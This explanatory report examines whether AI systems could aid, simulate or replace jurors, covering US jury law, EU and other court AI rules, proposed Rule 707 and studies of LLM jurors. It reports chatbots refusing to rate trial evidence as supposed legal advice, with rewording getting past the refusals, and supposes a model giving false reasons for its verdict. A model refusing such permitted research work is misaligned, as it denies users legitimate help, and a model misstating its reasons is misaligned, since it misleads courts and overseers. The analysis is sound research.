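# What an AI would need to take part in jury fact-finding

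## What a jury does and the roles an AI could play

A jury is a group of citizens who decide the disputed facts in a trial. Juries exist mainly in common-law systems, which grew out of English law and include those of the United States, Canada and Australia. Lawyers call whoever decides the facts the fact-finder, which is usually a jury but sometimes a judge sitting alone. Since the arrival of chatbots such as ChatGPT, lawyers have rehearsed cases on AI systems, researchers have had these systems deliberate with one another, and some courts have begun testing them as assistants to judges. Whether an AI system could properly help a jury, join one or replace one depends on what jurors have to do and what it takes to do it well.

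### How a jury trial runs

Practice varies from country to country, but the US federal courts follow a fairly typical pattern. Court officials draw names at random from the community and summon a panel. The judge, sometimes with the lawyers, then questions the panel to find and remove people who cannot be impartial. This questioning, called voir dire, covers whether anyone knows the parties, has a stake in the result or holds a prejudice that might affect the verdict. According to the *Handbook for Trial Jurors* of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, either side may challenge any number of people for cause. Each side also has a fixed number of peremptory challenges, which need no stated reason. Lawyers may not use these to exclude people for their race, ethnicity or gender, a limit that the U.S. Courts guide to criminal trials traces to the Supreme Court's 1986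 decision in *Batson v. Kentucky*.

The remaining jurors swear to decide the case "upon the law and the evidence". The lawyers open by saying what they expect the evidence to show. The side that has to prove its case then calls its witnesses first. This is the prosecution in a criminal trial and the plaintiff, the person suing, in a civil one. The other side cross-examines those witnesses and may call its own. The lawyers then make their closing arguments. Nothing they say in their openings or closings counts as evidence. Finally, the judge gives jury instructions on the law that jurors must apply and the evidence they may use.

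The jury then deliberates in private. A federal criminal jury normally has twelve members, and all of them must agree before it can convict or acquit. Jurors with a question send the judge a note, and the judge may answer it but may not interpret the facts for them. If they report a deadlock, the judge can urge them to reconsider and, if that fails, declare a mistrial. The verdict is only guilty or not guilty in a criminal case, or for the plaintiff or the defendant in a civil one. Jurors normally give no reasons, and they may refuse interviews afterwards.

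The standard of proof sets how sure jurors must be before they may decide for the side that has to prove its case. In most civil cases the standard is a preponderance of the evidence, which means that the claim is more likely true than not. U.S. Courts' *Types of Juries* describes this standard as much lower than the criminal one, because nobody's freedom is at issue. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Some theorists turn the criminal standard into a probability, but courts state it in words. *Common Words and Phrases Relating to Jury Service*, the glossary of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, defines an acquittal as meaning only that the prosecution has not proved guilt to the required standard, so an acquittal is not a finding of innocence.

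Judges decide what the law is and which evidence the jury may hear, and they can acquit a defendant if the prosecution's evidence is too weak to support a conviction. They also choose the sentence, except in federal death-penalty cases, where the jury does. Other countries divide the work differently. In Japan, citizens and professional judges decide both the verdict and the sentence together.

### What a language model does with a case

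A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text. It computes a probability for each possibility, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers train the model further on human ratings and other feedback to make its answers useful. The prompt is the text that sets the task, such as a case summary, the judge's instructions and a request for a verdict.

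The same prompt can produce different verdicts. The software usually picks each next word partly at random, favoring the more probable words, and an early difference can change the rest of the answer. A model that has just written that a witness was "evasive" will continue differently from one that has written "credible". The user's prompt is also rarely the whole input, because the company running a chatbot can add hidden instructions and change them without notice. Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, suspected such instructions when they asked chatbots to invent realistic jurors. One chatbot described the lead character of the television comedy *The Office*, a man in his forties from Scranton, Pennsylvania, who managed a paper company. A single verdict from a model is thus weak evidence of how that model would generally decide, so a serious test repeats the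 case many times.

### Four roles, and what a mistake costs in each

The least powerful role is the simulated juror, a language model told to answer as a particular kind of human juror would. Trial lawyers have long paid for mock juries, people who judge a staged or written case with no legal effect, and a simulated juror is a cheap substitute. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), for instance, presents its set of criminal cases and juror profiles as a way for lawyers to rehearse a trial and revise their strategy. A bad simulation can hurt the client, who may turn down a settlement because the simulated jury favored their side. Harrington and Stillwell point to a less obvious risk. American judges often have to ask how a "reasonable juror" would take a piece of evidence, and if courts let a model answer, its caricature of ordinary people could end up in legal doctrine.

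An AI adviser helps a human fact-finder but has no vote. Judges in Los Angeles County are testing one that helps write rulings. According to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026), the county's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, worries that the tool's drafts will sway judges who have not yet done their own analysis. For jurors, the legal news site Above the Law has suggested a more modest tool that would let them ask questions about the evidence.

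Hochman's worry has experimental support, at least among laypeople. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases, each with witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. A supposed AI system assessed each defendant, correctly in the first two cases and wrongly in the third. In the third, 66.2 per cent of the people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were accurate, against 36.8 per cent of those who saw it first. Seeing the assessment first helped in the first two cases about as much as it hurt in the third. Of the people who saw it first, 63.2 per cent got both right, against 35.1 per cent of those who judged unaided.

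Making jurors commit to a judgment before they see any advice did little to improve the final decision. Of the participants who judged first, then saw the wrong assessment and could revise, 43.2 per cent ended up accurate, not significantly more than the 34.2 per cent of those who had not judged first. Few participants in either group copied the error outright (25 of the 150). More of them chose a "medium" probability of guilt. A criminal juror who holds that view has to acquit, so errors of this kind would probably free guilty defendants more often than they convicted innocent ones.

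It is less clear whether jurors would trust a machine's advice as much as a judge's. In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) told Japanese participants that a judge and an AI disagreed over whether a killer should go to prison, and found no preference for either. Because the two always disagreed, the result does not show whether participants trusted both equally or were equally indifferent to both. Jurors might also consult an AI without approval, and an article in the National Law Review calls it naive to assume that generative AI has not already reached the jury room. Jurors are not allowed to rely on private sources of information, because the parties deserve a chance to answer everything that counts against them. The parties cannot answer what a chatbot tells a juror if they do not know about it, and they are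 unlikely to find out because juries deliberate in private.

An AI juror gives its own verdict. On a jury with human members and a unanimity rule, its vote alone could not convict anyone, but it could still block a verdict or persuade the others to reach a wrong one. The closest experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used panels of one human and two models to judge disputed claims about science and technology rather than trial cases. The humans became modestly more accurate, while the models did not improve and stayed confident.

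In the last role, AI jurors replace the jury altogether, as three chatbots did in a mock trial described in UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial*. A mistake here is a wrongful conviction or a wrongful acquittal, with no human juror to catch it. It is also likely to recur. A federal trial juror hears at most one case, so one person's odd theory about nervous witnesses does limited damage. A model that applied the same theory would do so in every courtroom that used it. Putting twelve copies of the model on one jury would offer little protection, since they would tend to make the same mistakes on the same cases.

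### Matching human jurors and finding facts well

Research on AI jurors could aim to build a system that reproduces what human jurors would decide, faults included, or one that finds the facts well. These aims are easy to confuse. Harrington and Stillwell's abstract opens with "Can AI replace human jurors?" and then restates the question as whether models can predict how jurors interpret evidence. A good answer to the second question does not settle the first.

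A study led by the psychologist Pekka Santtila shows that the same trait can suit an AI to one of these roles and not the other. The study gave sexual assault cases to models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* reports that the models were more consistent than human jurors and more reluctant to convict, but showed the same psychological biases. The shared biases are useful to a lawyer who wants to predict a real jury, while the consistency is a defect because real juries vary. The reverse is true for a court that wants correct verdicts. The reluctance to convict is harder to judge. The models may have been applying the standard of proof properly or failing to recognize strong evidence, and a comparison with human jurors cannot show which.

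Human agreement has some authority on certain questions. Legal questions often depend on what a "reasonable person" would have done, and what ordinary people think is at least part of the answer. *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (Duke Today, 2026) reports that researchers at Duke University compared chatbots' judgements of reasonableness with people's and found them close but not perfect. But twelve people can agree about whether the defendant was in the shop on Tuesday and still be wrong. Jurors also misapply the law. The ABA Journal cites a study by Shari Seidman Diamond, a lawyer and psychologist, in which jurors misunderstood their instructions in 17 per cent of cases. An AI that imitated jurors perfectly would reproduce those misunderstandings.

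The more demanding target is difficult to assess because the right answer in a real trial is rarely known. Carro and colleagues could score accuracy because their claims had known answers. Agudo and colleagues relied on earlier participants' ratings of which way each witness statement pointed, so even their answer key partly reflected human opinion.

### From a juror's duties to an AI's properties

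The duties in the handbook for federal jurors translate fairly directly into properties that a test could look for.

| A juror's duty | The property an AI would need | An example of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set aside prejudice and personal interest | Impartiality | The verdict changes with the defendant's race |
| Decide on the evidence, to the required standard | Sound weighing of evidence | A strong suspicion leads to a conviction |
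| Apply the law as the judge states it | Obedience to lawful instructions | Evidence the judge has excluded affects the verdict |
| Listen to other jurors, but keep an opinion that survives their arguments | Openness to good argument only | Repetition or flattery changes the vote |
| Be truthful in voir dire and in the jury room | Honest reasons | The stated reasons played no part in the decision |

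An AI would face a stronger demand for honest reasons than a human jury, which can return its verdict without explanation. This demand is closer to what the law expects of judges. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, list transparency and reasoning that the parties and higher courts can scrutinise among the basic requirements of judging. They also warn that a system might decide a case on weak evidence without applying the burden of proof, the rule that determines who loses when the evidence is insufficient. Its reasoning could sound reasonable even if it had failed to apply this rule, which protects the defendant.

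These properties include both capabilities and alignment properties, which need different tests. A capability is something a system is able to do. An alignment property is a lasting feature of what the system aims at or whom it obeys. Suppose a judge tells the jury to ignore a confession. One model loses track of the instruction in a long transcript. That is a failure of capability, and a more capable model may well avoid it. Another model can state the instruction and explain its purpose, but still convicts because of the confession. More capability will not necessarily fix this, and it could make things worse by helping the model give a more convincing false reason for its verdict. A quiz on the instruction would catch only the first model. To catch the second, a tester has to run the case with and without the confession and compare the verdicts.

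In a milder case that has already occurred, Harrington and Stillwell asked chatbots to rate a piece of evidence "as if you were a juror", and some refused on the ground that this would be legal advice. Chatbots can easily rate evidence on a ten-point scale, so these refusals almost certainly resulted from how their developers had trained or instructed them.

*12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) restaged the film *12 Angry Men*, in which a lone dissenter gradually wins over eleven other jurors, with language models as the jurors. Most runs ended in a hung jury, although the task required a unanimous verdict. The only model to reach a verdict, Llama-4-Scout, was not the highest-ranked on standard benchmarks, and the paper concludes that flexibility matters more than capability for human-like deliberation. It also describes the deadlocks as a refusal to comply, which seems too harsh. Federal jurors have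 a duty to reach a verdict if they can, but they don't have to give up an opinion they are convinced is correct. A count of verdicts also cannot show whether a model that changes its vote easily is responding to good arguments or to pressure.

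## What the law asks of jurors and of AI in court

The European Union's AI Act, the proposed US rule on AI evidence and the official guidance for judges in England and Wales set no minimum score or test of values that an AI would have to pass before acting as a juror. These are prominent rules but not the only ones, so a court elsewhere may have set such a requirement. Human jurors don't need a minimum score either. Under American law, eligibility for jury service depends mostly on who people are. Courts then rely on voir dire, the judge's instructions and deliberation to make jurors' judgment good enough. An AI would therefore fail some of the existing requirements however well it weighed evidence, and would pass others without showing any ability.

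### Who may serve on a federal jury

Under 28 U.S.C. 1865, as worded in Justia's *2022 US Code* (2022), the court must accept "any person" as qualified for federal jury service unless one of five disqualifications applies. The table is based on that text and on the plainer summary in *Qualifications, Excuses, and Exemptions*, from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida.

| Requirement | Could an AI meet it? |
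| --- | --- |
| US citizenship | No. Only people can be citizens. |
| Age of at least 18 and a year's residence in the district | No. A model has a release date and runs on servers somewhere, but it has no age or home in the legal sense. |
| Ability to read, write, speak and understand English | Yes. |
| No mental or physical infirmity that prevents satisfactory service | Unclear. "Infirmity" has no settled meaning for software. |
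| No pending felony charge, and no felony conviction unless civil rights have been restored | Yes, but only because nobody can charge it with a crime. |

Only the language requirement sets a level of skill, and it requires just enough written English to fill out the juror qualification form. The infirmity clause excludes people whose condition would stop them from serving, but it does not test how well everyone else reasons. Congress could assume that a healthy adult can follow a story, has some experience of liars and would hate to send an innocent person to prison, but nobody can assume this about a language model. If Congress deleted the requirements for citizenship, age and residence, a model might qualify without anyone knowing whether it can decide a case.

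A companion provision, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Discrimination prohibited*, forbids excluding any citizen from federal jury service because of race, color, religion, sex, national origin or economic status. It protects only citizens, so an AI excluded from a jury would have no claim under it.

### What the Constitution adds

Congress can rewrite a statute but cannot by itself change the Sixth Amendment, which guarantees criminal defendants "an impartial jury of the State and district" where the crime took place. Impartiality is probably the constitutional requirement an AI is most likely to meet. In *Irvin v. Dowd* (1961), the Supreme Court accepted that jurors may have heard about a case, and even formed an impression of it, if they can put that impression aside and decide on the evidence in court. A model whose training data included news reports of the crime is in a similar position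 to a juror who has read about it.

The Court still overturned Irvin's conviction. Eight of the twelve jurors had said before the trial that they thought him guilty, and their promises to be fair did not persuade the justices. A model's promise to be fair deserves no more trust. But a tester can change the names and places in the case to make the model less likely to recognize it, then check whether the verdict changes, which isn't possible with a juror who has already read about the case in the newspaper.

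The Court has also interpreted the amendment to require that jurors come from a pool that represents a fair cross-section of the community. Under *Duren v. Missouri* (1979), a defendant who claims a violation must show that the pool underrepresents a distinctive group and that the selection system is the cause. In that case, women made up 54 per cent of the adults in the county but only about 15 per cent of its weekly jury panels, largely because Missouri exempted any woman who asked.

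The fair cross-section requirement is one of the few parts of jury law that uses numbers, and those numbers are counts of people. A company could tell twelve copies of a model to answer as twelve different residents and match the census exactly, but no resident would be taking part, and better imitation would not fix that. The requirement applies to the pool from which jurors are drawn, not to the twelve people who end up on the jury, so it protects residents' chance of being chosen but does not guarantee any particular mix of opinions in the jury room.

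*Williams v. Florida* (1970) is more promising for an AI, though only in part. The Court upheld a robbery conviction by a six-person jury after asking what a jury is for and whether six people could serve that purpose. It held that the jury's essential feature is to place "the commonsense judgment of a group of laymen" between the accused and the accuser, with the community taking part and sharing responsibility for the result. Researchers can test a model's common sense, for example by checking whether it notices that a man with a broken leg is unlikely to have climbed a fence, but a model that passed would still not be a layperson or a member of the community.

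Eight years later, in *Ballew v. Georgia*, the Court held that five jurors were too few. Justice Harry Blackmun's opinion drew on studies suggesting that smaller groups deliberate less well and make more mistakes. Evidence about performance has therefore helped decide what counts as a jury, although that evidence only compared larger and smaller groups of people.

*Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020) makes that kind of argument harder. A Louisiana jury had convicted Evangelisto Ramos of murder by ten votes to two, and he received life without parole. The Supreme Court held that the Sixth Amendment requires a unanimous verdict to convict anyone of a serious offense, in state as well as federal courts. In his opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch relied on what trial by jury meant when Americans adopted the amendment, and declined to reconsider whether unanimity was useful enough to keep. Under that approach,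 proof that AI jurors made fewer mistakes than human ones would be irrelevant. In 2022, dissenting from the Court's refusal to hear *Khorrami v. Arizona*, Gorsuch argued that *Williams* itself was wrong.

An AI jury could satisfy the unanimity rule, perhaps too easily. When twelve people start out divided and end up agreeing, they have usually had to answer one another's doubts. Copies of one model tend to share their mistakes, so they could reach the unanimous verdict *Ramos* requires without any such argument.

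Consent does not get around these cases in a criminal court. A federal defendant may give up the right to a jury if the judge and the prosecution agree, but a judge then tries the defendant instead.

### Rules for AI tools that help judges

Rules written for AI in court mostly concern assistance to judges. The most detailed is the EU's AI Act, which attaches extra duties to AI systems it classes as "high-risk". These include systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to the facts. It is not obvious whether a jury is a judicial authority. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) cite rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that extend the term beyond judges to other authorities taking part in criminal justice. Those rulings concerned prosecutors and arrest warrants, but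 by the same reasoning a jury would probably count.

The Commission's examples show how the Act would treat an AI adviser like the one suggested for jurors, which would answer questions about the evidence. A tool is not high-risk if it only finds where a topic came up in a recording, or arranges documented events into a timeline without evaluating them. If it also picks out the key arguments or assesses what matters for the decision, it may well be high-risk. A system that drafts judgments is high-risk. This part of the Act does not cover software that lawyers use for their own side, because lawyers do not act on a court's behalf. That exclusion would seem to apply to a mock jury of simulated jurors.

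The AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, the Commission's online guide, describes a tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and points out factual questions the draft has missed. The tool is exempt from the high-risk duties, but only if it does not assess credibility, determine what happened or suggest how to answer a factual question. Those three tasks come very close to defining the jury's work, and an AI juror would do all of them.

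High-risk status brings duties on accuracy and human oversight. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and providers must declare how accurate their system is and how they measured it. The article sets no minimum figure, though technical standards may later provide one. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), these standards will set out how providers can comply, and a system that meets them will be presumed to meet the corresponding duties. But a standard for judicial software in general might have little to do with deciding whether a witness is lying.

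None of these duties applies yet to AI in court. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

The EU AI Act's clearest statement about who should decide cases is in Recital 61, which allows AI to support judges but says that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". A recital explains the purpose of an EU law and guides its interpretation, but it does not create a duty by itself, even when it uses the word "must".

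South Korea's 2025 judicial guidelines come somewhat closer to naming properties that a tester could measure. According to *TriBench-Ko* (2026), they require AI output in court to be verifiable, consistent and subordinate to the judge's authority. The paper uses the guidelines and the EU Act to build a benchmark of 1,414 true-or-false questions based on Korean court decisions. The benchmark tests consistency by repeating and rewording questions, and deference to the user by adding a leading prompt and checking whether the answer changes. Other questions test for what the paper calls adjudicative overreach, in which a model asked to assist a judge starts making the judge's decisions.

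The benchmark shows that a court could score models on at least some of these general principles. The 13 models tested did poorly at finding relevant precedents and often failed to notice when a statement left out legally important information. But fewer than 200 of the questions concern evidence, and those cover the link between a document and the claim it is meant to support, so a model could answer them all correctly and still be unable to choose between two conflicting witnesses. The benchmark also doesn't set a score at which a model is good enough for courts to use.

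UNESCO has issued guidelines on AI use for courts in any country. Daily Sun's *UNESCO outlines ethical rules for AI use in courts* (2025) reports that they contain fifteen principles, including transparency, accountability and human oversight. CADE Project's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* describes a framework that puts human judgement at the center of judicial decisions and covers auditability, meaning outsiders can check what a system did. A court could verify that a system keeps records, but a principle of transparency does not set an acceptable error rate.

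Under the guidance for judges in England and Wales, judges are personally responsible for whatever appears in their name, so they must check anything an AI produces. The guidance also warns them against using chatbots for legal analysis. In Brazil, judges may use AI to support their work but also remain responsible for the final decision, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*. Neither approach requires a minimum accuracy, and both rely on the judge to catch mistakes.

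### Proposed Rule 707 and AI evidence before a jury

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, which is not in force, is the closest American law has come to a reliability test for machine output put before a jury. It responds to a gap in the existing rules. Rule 702 requires expert witnesses to show that their methods are reliable, including any AI they rely on, but a party might offer the AI's output without an expert, through a witness who merely ran the program. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) reproduces an article abstract in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. Such testimony would give the jury something close to an AI's verdict as evidence.

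The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, proposed to close the gap by holding such output to the standard for expert testimony. The party offering it would have to show that it will help the fact-finder, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable principles and methods, reliably applied to the case. A redraft from May 2026 would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system works. In exceptional circumstances other proof would be enough, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies "indicating a low rate of error", though the committee does not say how low. In each case, a judge would decide whether the party had shown that the output was more likely than not reliable.

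The committee's explanatory note is more useful than the rule itself for designing a test for an AI juror. It tells judges to consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether its training data represents the relevant population, and whether others can reproduce or audit its output. Judges should also consider whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system and whether the opposing side can get access to it. A chatbot whose owner can change its hidden instructions without notice would have difficulty meeting several of these criteria.

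According to the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown it to be reliable. But an expert can overcome that objection by describing how the developer trained the system and presenting studies that show few errors. This concession makes sense for face-comparison software, which researchers can test on thousands of photographs of known people. It would help an AI juror much less, because the right answer in a real trial is seldom known.

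Bellin would fill the gap with the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them outside court. Under this proposal, an AI's statement would also count as hearsay, and the existing exceptions would help judges decide which statements to admit. The committee thinks the hearsay rule probably does not fit, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. That seems a better argument for caution about AI evidence than against Bellin's proposal, since courts already exclude much human hearsay because the speaker is not there to answer questions. The committee's own draft leaves the same problem unsolved. In the draft's note, the committee concedes that the inability to cross-examine "is a concern" and suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

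The proposal's prospects are uncertain. The original version was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Most commenters thought the phrase "machine-generated" was too broad, and a few thought any rule was premature. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association were among those who replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee narrowed the wording to "artificial intelligence" and added a duty to notify the other side, but it did not send the new draft out for comment. Bellin's abstract states that the proposal "did not survive" its comment period. That is true of the original text, but it is too early to conclude that the idea has failed.

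In September the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (2026), which supervises the drafters, still listed Rule 707 as under consideration. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the drafters had scheduled a symposium for October to examine whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if the rule took effect, it would govern what a party may show the jury and would not authorize an AI to serve as a juror.

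### Jurors who consult chatbots

A juror who asks a chatbot about the case breaks the ban on private sources of information even if no instruction mentions AI. The National Law Review article on jurors' use of AI argues that a chatbot is more dangerous than a web search because its answer sounds like legal advice. A juror who asks what negligence means may get a confidently worded definition from another state or a different kind of case. The article urges lawyers to ask about AI during voir dire and to request instructions that ban it by name, since some jurors may not think of a chatbot as "internet research".

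England and Wales go further and make private research by jurors a crime, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. The offense, which Parliament added to the Juries Act 1974 as section 20A in 2015, covers jurors who deliberately seek information during the trial when they know, or ought to know, that it may be relevant. The listed examples include searching the internet and asking a question, so the offense also covers using a chatbot for this research.

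Enforcing the ban is much harder. An American court has to establish that misconduct took place and then decide whether it affected the verdict. If a juror used a chatbot, the court may have to find out which one, what the juror asked and what it answered, while following rules that keep deliberations secret. According to the National Law Review article, there were no known reports as of June 2026 of a civil verdict being overturned because a juror had used AI. That is weak evidence that jurors obey the ban, since a juror who uses AI at home is unlikely to be caught.

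The ban is also hard to apply to AI jurors and court-approved AI advisers. Human jurors may use their general knowledge but may not look up facts about the case. A model's training mixes general knowledge with such facts. Cutting off its internet access would stop new searches, but it would not remove the influence of a news report about the defendant, or another state's definition of negligence, in its training data.

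### An AI arbitrator

Arbitration avoids many of these obstacles because the parties can agree to give up a court trial and let a private decision-maker settle their dispute. The American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that administers such cases, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. At launch it handled two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, without live witnesses, and both sides had to opt in. The system analyzes the parties' submissions and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues as the final award.

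This use involves real decisions, but the association chose conditions that make the work unusually suitable for a language model. Nobody has to judge a nervous witness, the standard of proof is the lower civil one, and the loser pays money rather than going to prison. The developers also trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards, which should help it decide as experienced arbitrators have. That consistency is valuable to companies that want a predictable result, but it doesn't show that the arbitrators found the facts correctly.

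Human review is probably the least certain of the safeguards. The arbitrator starts from the AI's draft, and in the Spanish experiment a wrong AI assessment was so harmful because volunteers saw it before making their own judgment. Professional arbitrators may resist a bad draft better than those volunteers did. The association could test this by having some arbitrators decide the same disputes without the draft and comparing the awards.

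## Predicting how human jurors will decide

Lawyers do not need a court's permission to rehearse a case on simulated jurors, so the rules that would keep an AI off a jury hardly affect this use. Marc Matheny, an Indianapolis attorney quoted by the ABA Journal, says law firms already use AI to predict jury verdicts. To be useful, a panel of simulated jurors has to reproduce real people's prejudices and disagree about as much as real people do.

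Disagreement among jurors matters because a federal criminal jury's verdict must be unanimous. If 90 per cent of the people in a district would vote to convict, twelve people drawn at random from that district would all favor conviction at the outset only about 28 per cent of the time. A model that always gave the most common answer would predict twelve votes to convict in every run, so a prosecutor using it would get no warning of a holdout.

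### Two ways to measure a bad prediction

Harrington and Stillwell used two measures to compare simulated jurors with real people. The mean absolute error is the average gap between the model's rating and the person's, regardless of which is higher. The mean signed error is the average of the model's rating minus the person's, so overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Suppose three people rate a piece of evidence 3, 6 and 9 out of 10, and three models each predict all three ratings.

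| | Juror 1 | Juror 2 | Juror 3 | Mean absolute error | Mean signed error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human rating | 3 | 6 | 9 | | |
| Model A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Model B | 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 | −2 |
| Model C | 9 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Models A and B have the same mean absolute error, but a lawyer could easily correct B by adding two points to every rating. Model A predicts the average correctly but none of the disagreement. Model C has the highest mean absolute error, although it predicts the right three ratings and assigns them to the wrong people. A lawyer who wanted to know how a panel might split would learn more from C than from A, so a low mean absolute error is not enough to make a simulated jury good.

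### One confession in four wordings

Harrington and Stillwell recruited about 1,200 American adults eligible for federal jury service. Each read about George and William, who are on trial together for armed robbery. The researchers told participants to believe a statement George had made to the police. Participants then rated, from 0 to 10, how much more likely the statement made them to find William guilty.

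The study's four pieces of evidence were versions of this statement, and each participant saw only one. In three, George says he committed the robbery with "William", with "the other person", or with someone whose name is left blank. In the fourth, George says that on the drive to the scene he talked with a man called John about killing the victims. This implicates William only because William later testifies that he heard the two men talking in the car. The wordings follow a line of Supreme Court cases about when a co-defendant's confession is too damaging for a jury to hear.

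The models received the same text, along with the sex, ethnicity, political affiliation, income and education of a real participant, and had to predict that person's rating of the evidence. GPT-4.1 missed by 2.52 points on average, Gemini 2.5 by 2.93 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 3.36. GPT-4.1's overestimates and underestimates almost cancelled out, giving a signed error of −0.04. Gemini's predictions were 0.81 points too high on average, and Claude's were 2.34 points too low.

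Harrington and Stillwell compare these errors with a human figure of 2.03 and conclude that even the best model was less consistent than real jurors. The comparison is a little unfair to the models. The 2.03 is the average distance between a participant's rating and the participants' mean, so it is roughly the error a program would make if it ignored the demographics and always answered with the mean, as Model A did. A fairer comparison is how well one randomly chosen participant's rating predicts another's. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, that prediction would miss by about 2.9 points. GPT-4.1 did better than that and Gemini did about as well. Still, a lawyer would have little reason to pay for a simulation that is less accurate than always guessing the mean, even if finding the mean requires a survey.

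Claude's error matters more because it is concentrated in the two vaguest wordings, "the other person" and the blank. Humans rated these about 6 on average, and Claude rated them just under 2. Claude often explained that the statement was little or no evidence against William because it did not name him. The participants seem to have worked out that the other person was probably the man sitting next to George. A judge who used Claude as a stand-in for the "reasonable juror" might decide that deleting William's name had protected him, even though real people still found the statement fairly incriminating.

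### Too little disagreement

Claude's simulated jurors also agreed with one another far more than the human participants did. On the two vague wordings, the standard deviation of Claude's ratings, which measures their spread, was below 0.7 at every level of education, compared with 2.2 to 2.7 for the human participants. Claude sometimes justified a low rating by writing that the juror had higher education, but its ratings were similar for simulated jurors who had only finished high school.

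Claude's spread was above 2.1 on the other two wordings, which looks much closer to the human spread, but part of it may come from pooling the two wordings. A model that gave every juror a 3 on one wording and an 8 on the other would have a standard deviation of 2.5, even with no disagreement between jurors who had seen the same evidence.

GPT-4.1 had the same fault on the wording that names William. It answered 9 for all 46 simulated Black jurors, all 33 whose education ended with a high school diploma and all 64 in one middle-income bracket. Harrington and Stillwell take this to mean that identity dictated the answer. A simpler explanation is that the model answered 9 for nearly everyone, which would make the groups uniform however the jurors were sorted. The models in Pekka Santtila's study of sexual assault cases were also more consistent than human jurors, so the narrow spread is probably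 not specific to this confession.

The evidence that the models exaggerated stereotypes is weaker than the article suggests. Claude underrated the evidence by almost the same amount when it simulated Black jurors (2.44 points) as when it simulated white jurors (2.36), and by less when it simulated Hispanic jurors (1.96). The article also gives two incompatible sets of averages for Gemini's simulated Republicans and Democrats. The Republicans are much harsher than the Democrats in one set and slightly more lenient in the other.

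Stereotyping was easier to see in earlier tests, when Harrington and Stillwell let older versions of the models invent the jurors. The models produced the paper company manager from *The Office*, a 102-year-old who worked as both a marine biologist and a DJ, and a surprising number of activists and podcasters. Filtering the profiles against census and employment data made them more realistic, with more postal clerks and nursing assistants. But the jurors' opinions were still stereotyped in these informal tests. A Latina nurse was more likely to raise discrimination, and a white veteran often emphasized law and order.

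In the same early trials, chatbots refused to give what they classed as legal advice. Claude refused most of the time, even when the prompt described the task as academic research. Small wording changes, such as replacing "juror" with "participant", usually prevented the refusals. A lawyer will notice a refusal, but gets no such warning when the simulated jurors all reason alike and give plausible answers.

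Harrington and Stillwell then tried to build a better simulator by further training (fine-tuning) an open model, Mistral-7B, on their participants' answers. They report that its output became statistically consistent with the human responses on several questions. However, they had not yet set aside any answers for testing, so the model may have done little more than memorize the results for these four wordings. They also paired each question with the mean or most common human answer, which trains the model to give the typical response when simulated jurors already agree too much. Testing the model on a fifth wording would be better, and testing it on a different crime would be better still.

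### Attitudes predict more than demographics

Jurors' decisions may be hard to predict partly because sex, ethnicity, party, income and education are only weakly related to how someone judges a case. In Harrington and Stillwell's data, people within almost every demographic group disagreed about as much as people in the whole sample, and the average ratings of Democrats and Republicans differed by less than 0.4 points. Even a perfect model given only these traits could not have predicted individual ratings well.

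Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues (2026) had more useful information to work with in *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*. They gave 410 mock jurors a questionnaire about their backgrounds, experiences and attitudes, then asked them to decide a wrongful-termination case. To predict the verdicts, they used a random forest rather than a language model. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each a series of simple questions about the data. The researchers trained it on the answers and verdicts of 273 jurors, then used it to predict the verdicts of the other 137.

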